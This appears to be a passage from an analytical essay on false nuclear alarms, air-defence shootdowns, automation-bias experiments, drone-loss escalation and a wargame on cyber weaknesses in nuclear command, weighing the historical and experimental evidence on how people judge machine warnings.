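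Most of these papers are public because of the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that requests and publishes government records. In 2012 the Pentagon was still withholding large parts of Brown's June 1980 memo, including the missile counts, and the Archive was still asking the Air Force for NORAD's internal report on the November alarm. Other requesters have had less success; for example, the Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980* reports that most of the agencies the site asked denied having any documents.

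### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the new Soviet warning satellites. The system reported an American missile launch, and the count then rose to five. Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*) that a siren howled and the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) identifies sunlight as the likely cause. The sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite were briefly almost in line, and high clouds over the base would have reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

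Petrov decided within five minutes that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellites were new and had flaws. RFE/RL adds that Soviet radars were failing to confirm the launches, but this was weak evidence so early in the alarm. Forden and colleagues put the radars' warning time at no more than 15 minutes, against perhaps 30 for the satellites, so real missiles would not have appeared on radar until about 15 minutes after launch. At five minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack had begun. Unlike NORAD's officers, who could compare two working sources, Petrov had to weigh a satellite warning reported as certain against his own idea of how a war would start.

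Petrov's decision has become the standard example of a person overruling a computer and preventing nuclear war. The BBC article describes a Soviet retaliatory strike as almost certain had he passed the warning on as real. Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), admires what Petrov did but disagrees. He argues that the alarm went up the chain automatically and that at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. The Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, so the General Staff would at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If Podvig is right, the episode is still good evidence that an officer can distrust a computer's high-confidence warning, though it does little to show that war was close.

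This alarm is also much less well documented than the American ones. The sources are mainly interviews Petrov gave years later and brief mentions in semi-official Russian histories, one of which dates the alarm to July. Investigators questioned Petrov's conduct and, he believed, tried to make him a scapegoat, but Moscow has not published their findings.

Tension between the superpowers was high that autumn. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier. According to a speech by KGB chairman Yuri Andropov, published by the National Security Archive (2018), the agency's "main objective" since 1981 had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed this "war scare" in 1990 and concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", as The World's *Declassified document casts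 a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports.

The reviewers also described a KGB computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. It combined some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic indicators into a score for Soviet power, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet officials reportedly felt safe at 60 or above and regarded 40 as dangerously weak, and by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. VRYAN may be the closest Cold War precedent for an AI adviser on strategic warning. Its obvious weakness was that KGB officers abroad reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, said that many did so without believing them. No published document shows a Soviet leader acting on the score, and how frightened those leaders were is disputed. American intelligence analysts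 concluded in 1984 that Moscow did not expect an imminent war, and the historian Simon Miles has since argued that the scare was greatly exaggerated.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar correctly detected a rocket launch, but the rocket's purpose was unclear. Norwegian and American scientists had fired it from northern Norway to study the aurora. It climbed to 1,453 kilometres on a path that crossed an air corridor between the missile silos of North Dakota and Moscow, according to U.S. European Command's *This Week in EUCOM History*. Russian officers thought it might be an attack, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear launch. He and his advisers concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*. It fell into the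 sea after 24 minutes.

A former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but others doubt it. The Russia Matters article *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) cites several sources, including a former Russian diplomat, who say that officials in Moscow soon saw the mistake. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time. In 1996 the former CIA director James Woolsey spoke only of "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". Without the Russian command logs, it is hard to say how much of the reported alarm occurred within the Russian command and how much came from what Yeltsin told the press.

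### Crews that fired

Air defence crews have sometimes fired on the wrong target. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's data tapes that the combat system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft broadcasting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. Fogarty thought that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit what they expected may have played a major part.

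The Vincennes case fits the optimists' argument better than the argument that people trust machines too much, which it is sometimes cited to support. The passengers would have lived if the crew had believed the computer's readings. A program that reported "climbing, civilian code" in plain words might have helped.

By contrast, Patriot crews fired on false alarms during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An American battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. According to the British accident inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, the aircraft did not respond to the signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had trained on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. Ten days later, Patriots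 shot down an American Navy jet that had also been misidentified as a missile, killing its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. With so many aircraft and so few missiles, even a rare error can matter. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given about four false warnings along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

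Holding fire can also be a mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the same waters where the Vincennes later patrolled. The captain of the Vincennes knew that the Stark had not fired back and that 37 of its sailors had died.

### What separates the two groups

| Episode | Time | Independent check | Setting | Could the people judging the alarm fire? | Result |
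|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Under 6 minutes to rule out | Satellites and radars showed nothing | No Soviet-American crisis | No | Fighters and a command plane took off |
| June 1980 | Minutes to rule out; alerts lasted 33 and 17 minutes | Sensors showed nothing; posts disagreed | Tension over Afghanistan | No | Bomber crews started engines |
| September 1983 | Under 5 minutes | None yet | High tension | No | Petrov reported a false alarm |
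| January 1995 | 24-minute flight | Track led away from Russia | Low tension | Yes, the president | Russia stood down |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | Warship nearby judged it no threat | Gun battle | Yes | 290 killed |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Poor communications; no reply to signal | War | Yes | 2 killed |

The crews that fired had less time, were already in combat, could fire on their own authority and risked their own lives by waiting. This fits the claim that speed is dangerous, but these conditions occurred together, so we cannot tell from these cases which mattered most. Petrov's alarm helps a little, since he had little time, high tension and no useful second source, and still did not believe the warning. But he could not launch anything, so we cannot tell whether he would have been as sceptical with a weapon under his control and missiles heading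 for his bunker.

We can learn little from the two American alarms about a crisis between nuclear powers. The officers who checked NORAD's screens during the November alarm had no particular reason to expect a Soviet attack. Brezhnev wrote to Carter afterwards that the world could find itself on the brink without the president's knowledge. Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed this on as the sixth item in his evening report, after the hostages in Iran, the Rhodesia talks and medical teams for Nicaragua.

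Selection also distorts the comparison. The Vincennes and the Patriots are famous because they fired. Nobody has counted the crews who saw equally alarming data and held back, so we don't know how often short warnings in wartime lead to a mistaken shot. A fair test would take every aircraft that a crew or its equipment classified as hostile and compare how often crews fired with one minute of warning and with five.

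### How little survival proves

Five of these alarms were serious and ended without a nuclear war: 9 November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995. It is tempting to conclude that the risk in each was small. As with the 77 years without a nuclear war, the highest risk that the record allows, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would leave a one-in-twenty chance of such a record. For n independent alarms that each carry the same risk p, it is:

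p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five alarms, this upper limit is 45 percent. The count cannot rule out a risk that high, though the actual risk may have been far lower. Someone who beforehand considered risks of 1 percent and 10 percent per alarm equally likely would also learn little. The chance of surviving five alarms is 95 percent at the lower risk and 59 percent at the higher, so their belief in the lower risk should rise only from 50 to 62 percent.

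Counting smaller alarms makes the ceiling on the chance that any one alarm leads to nuclear war look lower. For the 147 possible threats of 1979 and early 1980, the ceiling is 2 percent per alarm. That is far too loose to be useful, because at 98 such alarms a year it would allow about two nuclear wars a year. Lowering it to one in a thousand would take almost 3,000 alarms that ended peacefully and were similar enough to pool.

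Knowing the procedures helps more than counting false alarms when judging how likely one was to cause a war. Petrov's alarm could have led to war only if the General Staff had believed it and something had then convinced Soviet officers that nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory. In June 1980, US officers would have had to overlook the fact that satellites and radars had detected no attack. An analyst can try to estimate the chance of each failure and multiply them, but the result will be far too low if one failure makes the next more likely.

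### Organisational accidents and redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan made this objection in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". When the parts of a system interact in many ways with little slack, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw. Adding backups creates more parts that can interact. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. He also thought officials learned too little because they preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than their own design of the command system.

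The official numbers allow a rough estimate of how often such a coincidence would happen by chance. The estimate uses 2.5 computer faults and 98 threatening-looking detections a year, and assumes that each takes ten minutes to clear up. A fault and a detection overlap if they begin within ten minutes of each other, which gives a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps is 2.5 × 98 × 20 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.009 a year, which is roughly a 9 percent chance in a decade. An overlap would still be far from a war, but officers would see a computer report of an attack and a sensor detection that seemed to confirm it. Overlaps could be much more frequent in a crisis, because both sides test and move their forces more and operators adjust their equipment.

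Defenders of the warning system argue that its redundancy worked. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system "corrects errors before they cascade", and Brzezinski passed on Brown's view that the system had been vindicated. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the machinery failed in June 1980 but people caught the mistake. They saw nothing improper in starting the bombers' engines, since launching a nuclear attack would have taken many more steps. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses their findings to argue that later writers have exaggerated the danger.

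Both sides expected most false alarms to end peacefully, so the peaceful outcomes don't show which side is right. They disagree about whether the organisation learns. Some of the evidence supports the defenders. NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980. After the June alarm, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed before alerting the bombers.

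NORAD was poor at preventing false alarms. Its staff had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 but did not get the money. Test data got into the live system again in March 1980, and the software fix failed in June. NORAD could never reproduce the exact November failure or make the suspect chip fail again in later tests, so it could not have been sure that it had found the causes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, blamed poor management and unsuitable computers. In 1985 the GAO found that the false events "have not stopped". Sagan therefore seems right that NORAD was bad at preventing errors, and his critics seem right that it was good at catching them in peacetime. Neither side can point to a major alarm during a nuclear crisis in these years.

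The analyst Bruce Blair added that the safeguards depend on policy. In the late 1970s, American war plans began to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way. A president who chose that option would have to act on warning data before any explosion could confirm it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Unlike the archives, experiments can include a comparison group that makes the same decision without the machine. The largest in a military setting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

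The pattern resembles Horowitz's account of how militaries first overrate a new technology and later learn its limits. But the experiment compared different people at one moment rather than following the same people as they learned. The participants were members of the public who faced no danger, so the result is better evidence of who is likely to over-trust a machine than of how much a trained crew would over-trust one under fire.

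An undergraduate thesis tested a situation closer to Petrov's. Its 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they saw 25 warning indicators and had less than two minutes to decide whether to strike first. In the last one the indicators looked fairly harmless, but an AI adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4 percent attacked. The figure was 8.8 percent among people without an AI and 9.1 percent among people who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake.

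These percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The difference between the reliable AI and no AI is about 23 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 41, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Most participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same bad advice from a human, so some of the apparent automation bias may be deference to any confident adviser.

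If the result holds for officers, it may explain why the crews of 1979 and 1980 were so sceptical of false alarms. They dealt with false indications every day and knew that the system could fail. AI of the kind Agahi describes, which filters out false missile tracks, would take that experience away. It could still be worthwhile. If the software cut threatening-looking false detections from 98 a year to five, officers would have to become about 20 times as likely to believe each one before they accepted more of them in total. In the experiment, a reliable AI made people only three to four times as likely to attack. Commanders could also keep crews sceptical by including simulated failures in their training, preferably on a separate computer, because simulated data set off the alarm of November 1979.

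## When a drone is shot down instead of a pilot

In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. If the Tornado had been a drone, Britain could have replaced what it lost. Studies of drone losses can test whether governments respond more mildly when they lose only a machine, and whether they take more risks with drones than with crewed aircraft.

Some worry that drones will cause more confrontations because governments lose less when one is shot down. Suppose a reconnaissance flight is worth 5 to a government, and a rival has a one-in-ten chance of shooting the aircraft down. If the government counts the loss of a crew as 100, the expected loss is 10 and the flight isn't worth the risk. If it counts the loss of a drone as 5, the expected loss is 0.5 and it sends the drone. UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter State Crisis* (2023), a paper from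 the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem low-risk to the state that uses them.

### Seven teams and a downed aircraft

In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested how people respond when an aircraft is shot down. He recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones, and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played a military planning staff and had 30 minutes to advise its commander on how to respond. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia is in a territorial dispute with an American ally and shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance plane in the ally's airspace. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four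 had died.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three teams that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, a higher alert level or a show of force in the air. Two of the other teams chose to hit Katunian military sites, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

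If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group one time in 35. But the third team's strikes depended on Katunia's interference. If we count only the two teams that planned to strike in any case, the chance is one in seven, so the result could easily be due to luck. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019), an earlier and fuller account, adds that one of the drone teams had agreed to destroy the missile site before it settled for a show of force. There were also only four drone teams. By the formula used for false alarms, no strikes by four teams is compatible with a true strike rate as high as 53 percent.

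The discussions are more informative than the count. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said that the gloves were off. All three teams that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's forces so that it could not attack again, and none of the drone teams did.

Lin-Greenberg had predicted that players would worry less about looking weak after losing a drone, but three of the four drone teams raised this worry, as did two of the three other teams. One drone team planned to send fighters with the next drone and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. That team held back after one loss but might not have done so after a second, which fits the rival idea that anger builds up over repeated incidents. The game could not test this because it ended with the team's first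 response and nobody played Katunia.

### When the pilot survives

In a dissertation, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 78 American officers to separate reactions to the loss of an aircraft from reactions to the death of its pilot. Every officer read that a rival had shot down an American surveillance aircraft in international airspace. Some read that it was a Global Hawk drone, and the rest read that it was a crewed U-2 whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They then chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. Lin-Greenberg also gave the same choice to 1,609 members of the American public.

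| What the rival shot down | Officers choosing an airstrike | Public choosing an airstrike |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot died | 57% | 27% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 26% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 32% | 16% |
| Drone | 21% | 8% |

The 36-point gap between the dead-pilot and drone groups, each with about 20 officers, has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 64 points. Lin-Greenberg's later article reports the same pattern among 158 officers.

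The rescued pilot is the most useful case for the claim about repair. The United States had lost only equipment, yet the public was twice as likely to want an airstrike as after the loss of a drone. People seem to respond to the attack on a person as well as to the loss. Making an aircraft replaceable might therefore do little to calm a crisis if someone is in it.

Wording could explain some of these differences. In a survey experiment, changing one detail can also change what readers assume about the rest of the scenario. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) call this problem a lack of information equivalence. Someone who reads that a government sent a drone may assume that the mission mattered less than if it had sent a pilot. Researchers could check by asking respondents how important they thought the mission was.

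The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already asked similar questions in 2016. In *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, 23 percent of Americans surveyed said they would respond to the loss of a drone by shooting down the rival's next military aircraft, compared with 64 percent after the loss of a crewed aircraft. A group of mostly American experts answered very similarly. Respondents who had served in the armed forces were more willing than others to escalate over a drone but no more willing over a crewed aircraft, so the gap was narrower among the people most likely to advise on such a decision.

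The American result did not fully hold in India. Indians were much more willing than Americans to escalate after losing a drone, and their willingness to escalate did not differ by a statistically significant amount between drones and crewed aircraft. CNAS suggests that long experience of fighting over Kashmir may be the reason. The American figures are a poor guide to a crisis between India and Pakistan.

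### Shootdowns between real states

Russia's losses to Turkey in 2015 come closest to a natural experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed over the border from Syria, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia did not attack Turkey itself, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with air-defence missiles to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions.

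Moscow could deny the first loss partly because Turkey had no prisoner or body to show. Lin-Greenberg found that during the Cold War, Washington generally refused to acknowledge its lost drones, even when rivals displayed the wreckage. However, countries don't always respond with force when their crews are killed. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969, and President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but did not order a strike.

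On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a drone that cost about $130 million, over the Gulf region. The World's *Ladder Theory Part I* (2022) credits the absence of a pilot with keeping the incident from becoming a war. President Trump gave this view some support when he told reporters that a pilot on board would have made "a big, big difference". But he also approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites. He said he called them off ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

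The episode is therefore weaker evidence for restraint than it first appears. The loss of a drone brought the United States within minutes of bombing Iran, and Trump may have had other reasons to stop, since he had campaigned against wars in the Middle East. A better comparison is the following December, when a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States, still under Trump, bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed and, a week after the rocket attack, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The contractor's death cannot explain all of this response, because militia supporters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad between the bombing and Soleimani's killing.

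The United States lost another drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. According to the US military, two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an MQ-9 Reaper in international airspace and one hit the drone's propeller, so its operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released video of the encounter and kept flying drones in the region, but did not retaliate with force.

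This fits the claim, but the United States was already trying hard to avoid a direct fight with Russia over Ukraine and might also have held back after losing a crewed aircraft. Six months earlier, a Russian fighter had released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane over the same sea, and Britain responded only with a protest and fighter escorts. Nobody was hurt, so the incident can't show what Britain would have done if the crew had died.

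India and Pakistan used far more drones in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and Pakistan shot down Indian jets. Over the next few days both countries sent drones across the border. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in one night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian ones. On 10 May each side attacked the other's air bases, and a ceasefire followed the same day.

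Judging by public statements, neither government treated the loss of its own drones as a reason to escalate, but the fighting grew while the drones were flying. The drones may have delayed the attacks on the air bases by giving both sides an option short of firing missiles. Or they may have made those attacks more likely by probing air defences and keeping both countries under fire. The sequence of events fits either explanation. The several hundred drones also belonged to one campaign, so researchers can't count them as several hundred separate incidents that failed to escalate.

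A captured pilot can make a crisis worse, but can also give the captor a way to ease it. In an earlier clash between the same countries, in February 2019, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot, and India reportedly threatened to fire missiles. Pakistan then released him, which helped to end the crisis. Returning a drone's wreckage would be a much smaller concession.

### Escalation per incident and the number of incidents

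This evidence is mainly about what happens after a shootdown, but the total risk of escalation also depends on how many shootdowns there are. If drones halved the chance that an incident escalates but tripled the number of incidents, the total risk would rise by half.

Two surveys give a rough idea of both quantities because they asked about every step from sending an aircraft to retaliating for its loss. Multiplying the three shares gives an index of how readily people would go through the whole sequence.

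| Share in favour | US public, 2016: drone | US public, 2016: crewed | US officers, 2018: drone | US officers, 2018: crewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the aircraft | 52% | 42% | 63% | 31% |
| Shooting down a rival's aircraft | 72% | 45% | 51% | 10% |
| Retaliating for the loss | 23% | 64% | 21% | 57% |
| All three multiplied | 8.6% | 12.1% | 6.8% | 1.8% |

Using drones instead of crewed aircraft lowers the overall likelihood of a shootdown followed by retaliation by about 30 percent on the CNAS figures for the public, but nearly quadruples it on Lin-Greenberg's figures for officers. In both surveys, the share in favour of retaliating over a drone is a little over a third of the share for a crewed aircraft. The results differ because the first two steps, multiplied together, make a drone shootdown twice as likely as a crewed one in the public's answers and ten times as likely in the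 officers'. Given that lower support for retaliation, drones raise the overall likelihood if they are shot down more than about 2.7 times as often as crewed aircraft.

The index is crude because it treats approving of an action as equivalent to taking it, and because it combines officers' answers about three different scenarios: a raid on a chemical weapons plant, an intruder near a base and a shootdown in international airspace. Only four of 39 officers would have shot down a crewed intruder. If four more had said they would, the officers' total would be about twice as high for drones as for crewed aircraft, instead of nearly four times as high. Even so, the comparison shows that the argument depends on how often states send drones and fire at them, which researchers have measured much less well than retaliation.

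A crew can also help deter an attack on an aircraft if a rival fears how its owner would respond to a death. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, seven teams chose aircraft for a reconnaissance flight near the Katunian border. Six sent only a drone. The seventh sent both a drone and a crewed plane because it thought Katunia would be less likely to fire on people. An Iranian commander described similar reasoning in 2019, when he said his forces had spared a crewed American patrol plane near the Global Hawk. His claim made Iran look restrained, so it is weak evidence on its own.

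### Are there more confrontations?

The reconnaissance game shows that planners prefer drones, but it doesn't show that drones lead to more flights, because every team had to send something. Replacing a crewed flight with a drone lowers the risk of escalation if the drone is no more likely to be shot down. The risk rises only if drones lead to more flights or make the other side more willing to shoot.

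The survey of officers tested more directly whether drones lead to extra flights. Of those who read that a drone would attack the chemical weapons plant, 63 percent would launch the raid, compared with 31 percent for a crewed bomber and 8 percent for ground troops. Among 303 members of the public who took the same survey, the type of force made no significant difference. It did make a difference in the larger public sample, but the chance of success mattered more. There, 77 percent approved of a drone raid when success was likely and 40 percent when it was not, while 61 percent approved of a crewed raid that was likely to succeed. Drones seem to lower the threshold for using force, but they don't remove the other reasons to hold back.

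Some real cases are consistent with this. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft but rarely violated Pakistan's airspace with them, according to Lin-Greenberg. In 2017, after building up its drone fleet, it sent several drones across the border. Pakistan shot one down that June, and Iran made no public comment. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) describes a similar contrast in Europe. In 2025, Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory, and NATO members typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing.

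In East Asia it is harder to tell whether drones caused the increase in intrusions. The Diplomat's *East Asia in the Era of Unmanned Wars* (2023) reports that growing Chinese intrusions, some of them uncrewed, forced Japan and Taiwan to patrol more. But China was also sending more ships and crewed aircraft, so its policy may have changed for reasons unrelated to drones. Taiwan has since tracked more of the intruders by radar instead of sending crews to meet them, which should reduce close encounters.

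Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, concludes that drones lead states to use force more often but that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts. The evidence for the second claim is better. To establish the first, researchers would need counts of crewed and uncrewed missions between the same rivals before and after one of them acquired drones. Armed forces rarely publish such counts, and the press mostly reports incidents in which somebody fired.

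### Someone was still flying them

People on the ground flew most of these drones or supervised their routes. The cases therefore show how governments react to losing equipment they can replace, and provide almost no evidence about machine judgement. Some of the weapons India used in 2025, such as the Israeli-made Harop, can home in on radar signals by themselves, but public accounts of the fighting do not establish how often they did. Dizikes quotes Lin-Greenberg listing greater autonomy as one of the open questions.

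The milder reaction to losing a remotely piloted drone might well carry over to a drone controlled by software, since both are equally replaceable, but rivals might interpret the software-controlled drone's behaviour differently. In the last of Lin-Greenberg's games, an attack aircraft flew towards an air base used by American forces and did not answer the radio. Teams that faced a crewed jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, defecting or unable to transmit. Teams that faced a drone were quicker to assume that Katunia had sent it on purpose, although two of the four briefly had doubts. In the matching survey, 59 percent of officers justified their response to a drone by citing hostile intent or the need to defend against it, compared with 36 percent for a crewed aircraft.

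It is reasonable to assume that a drone crossed a border deliberately when a person is steering it. If software chooses the route, an error may send the drone across without any officer ordering or noticing it. A rival who still assumes that every crossing is deliberate will more often respond to a threat that isn't there.

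## Hidden weaknesses in nuclear command: a wargame experiment

In a crisis, a government may misjudge its rival, and it may also doubt its own weapons if it suspects that an enemy can disable them. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to study this problem. The game contained no AI, but it bears on the claim about opacity because players had to make nuclear decisions while relying on networks whose flaws they could not see.

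### The crisis and the players

Each team played the cabinet of "Our State", whose neighbour "Other State" had equal military, economic and nuclear strength. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State. It then declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

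Between May 2018 and May 2020, 580 people in 115 teams played the game. Sessions took place online, at meetings in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and at places such as the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and MIT. Most players were Americans, and just over half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Teams of four to six discussed each scenario, wrote a plan and selected actions from a list of sixteen, including a nuclear alert and a nuclear attack. Nobody played Other State, and teams never learned how their plans would have turned out. Some sessions stopped after the first scenario, so only 97 teams played the second.

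The researchers randomly gave each team one of four combinations of handouts. Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a covert way into Other State's nuclear command network that would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons. The exploit had "a high probability of success", but nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last. Other teams read a nearly identical description of an exploit that Other State had against them, and learned that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. A third group received both handouts, and a control group learned that neither side had an exploit. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, so that if it didn't affect teams' decisions, a weaker one would be unlikely to do so.

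Theorists disagree about how such a weakness affects the use of nuclear weapons. Vulnerable teams should have used them most often if fear of losing the ability to retaliate leads governments to strike first, and least often if uncertainty makes governments cautious. A third theory is that overconfidence leads to nuclear use, in which case the teams with an exploit should have used them most often.

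### What the teams did

| | Exploit and weakness | Exploit only | Weakness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in first scenario | 30 | 27 | 30 | 28 |
| Nuclear alert, first scenario | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| Nuclear attack, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teams in second scenario | 26 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 92% | 82% | Had none | Had none |
| Nuclear attack, second scenario | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

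The percentages for nuclear attack correspond to about three teams with both an exploit and a weakness, and five with only an exploit. If exploits made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 270 chance that all eight teams were among the 50 with an exploit. The gap between 11 and 21 percent is much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about three times in ten. The differences in nuclear alerts in the first scenario could also easily be due to chance.

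Teams were keen to use the exploit. In the first scenario, 45 percent of teams with only an exploit used it, about twice the share among those that also had a weakness. Many teams that didn't use it were saving it for later or feared nuclear retaliation. In the second scenario, teams with a weakness were no longer less likely to use the exploit. A little over 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

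Teams often combined the exploit with other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 plans described a counterforce campaign, meaning one to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four did not use it. One team planned to hack the command network, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional attacks and then force Other State to surrender.

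### Pre-emption, caution or overconfidence

The pre-emption theory predicted nuclear use poorly. No team that had only a weakness launched a nuclear attack, and no team gave fear of the weakness as a reason to launch in its written plan. But with 23 teams that had only a weakness, zero launches is compatible with a true launch rate as high as 12 percent, which would be alarming in a real crisis.

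Pre-emption did appear, but as a cyberattack rather than a missile strike. One team with both an exploit and a weakness wrote that it had to assume its own network was compromised, so it would attack Other State's network to "buy time". A government that suddenly lost contact with its nuclear forces during an invasion might well think a nuclear strike had begun. The game ended before anyone could respond.

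The evidence that the weakness made players cautious comes mainly from what they said. Of those whose team had only a weakness, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it restrained their use of nuclear weapons. The control teams launched no nuclear attacks either, so the game can't show that the weakness reduced nuclear use. Some players also held back because they doubted their weapons would work, which is a different reason from being unsure what the enemy would do.

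Schneider and colleagues favour the overconfidence theory. Having the exploit clearly encouraged aggression, but a team that uses a weapon after reading that it will probably work is not necessarily overconfident. Better evidence of overconfidence is that some teams invented exploits they did not have, and others planned to patch a weakness even though the handout said it was unclear how. The researchers varied only whether a team had an exploit. To separate the effect of confidence from that of advantage, they would have had to give some teams a reliable exploit and others a doubtful one.

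### Handing over the launch decision

Schneider and colleagues report that many teams responded to the weakness by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or automating it. One vulnerable team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, and another would have brought its command network "to an autonomous level". A team with both an exploit and a weakness authorised lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful hack of the network. It planned to tell Other State about this policy, avoiding the mistake of keeping a deterrent secret.

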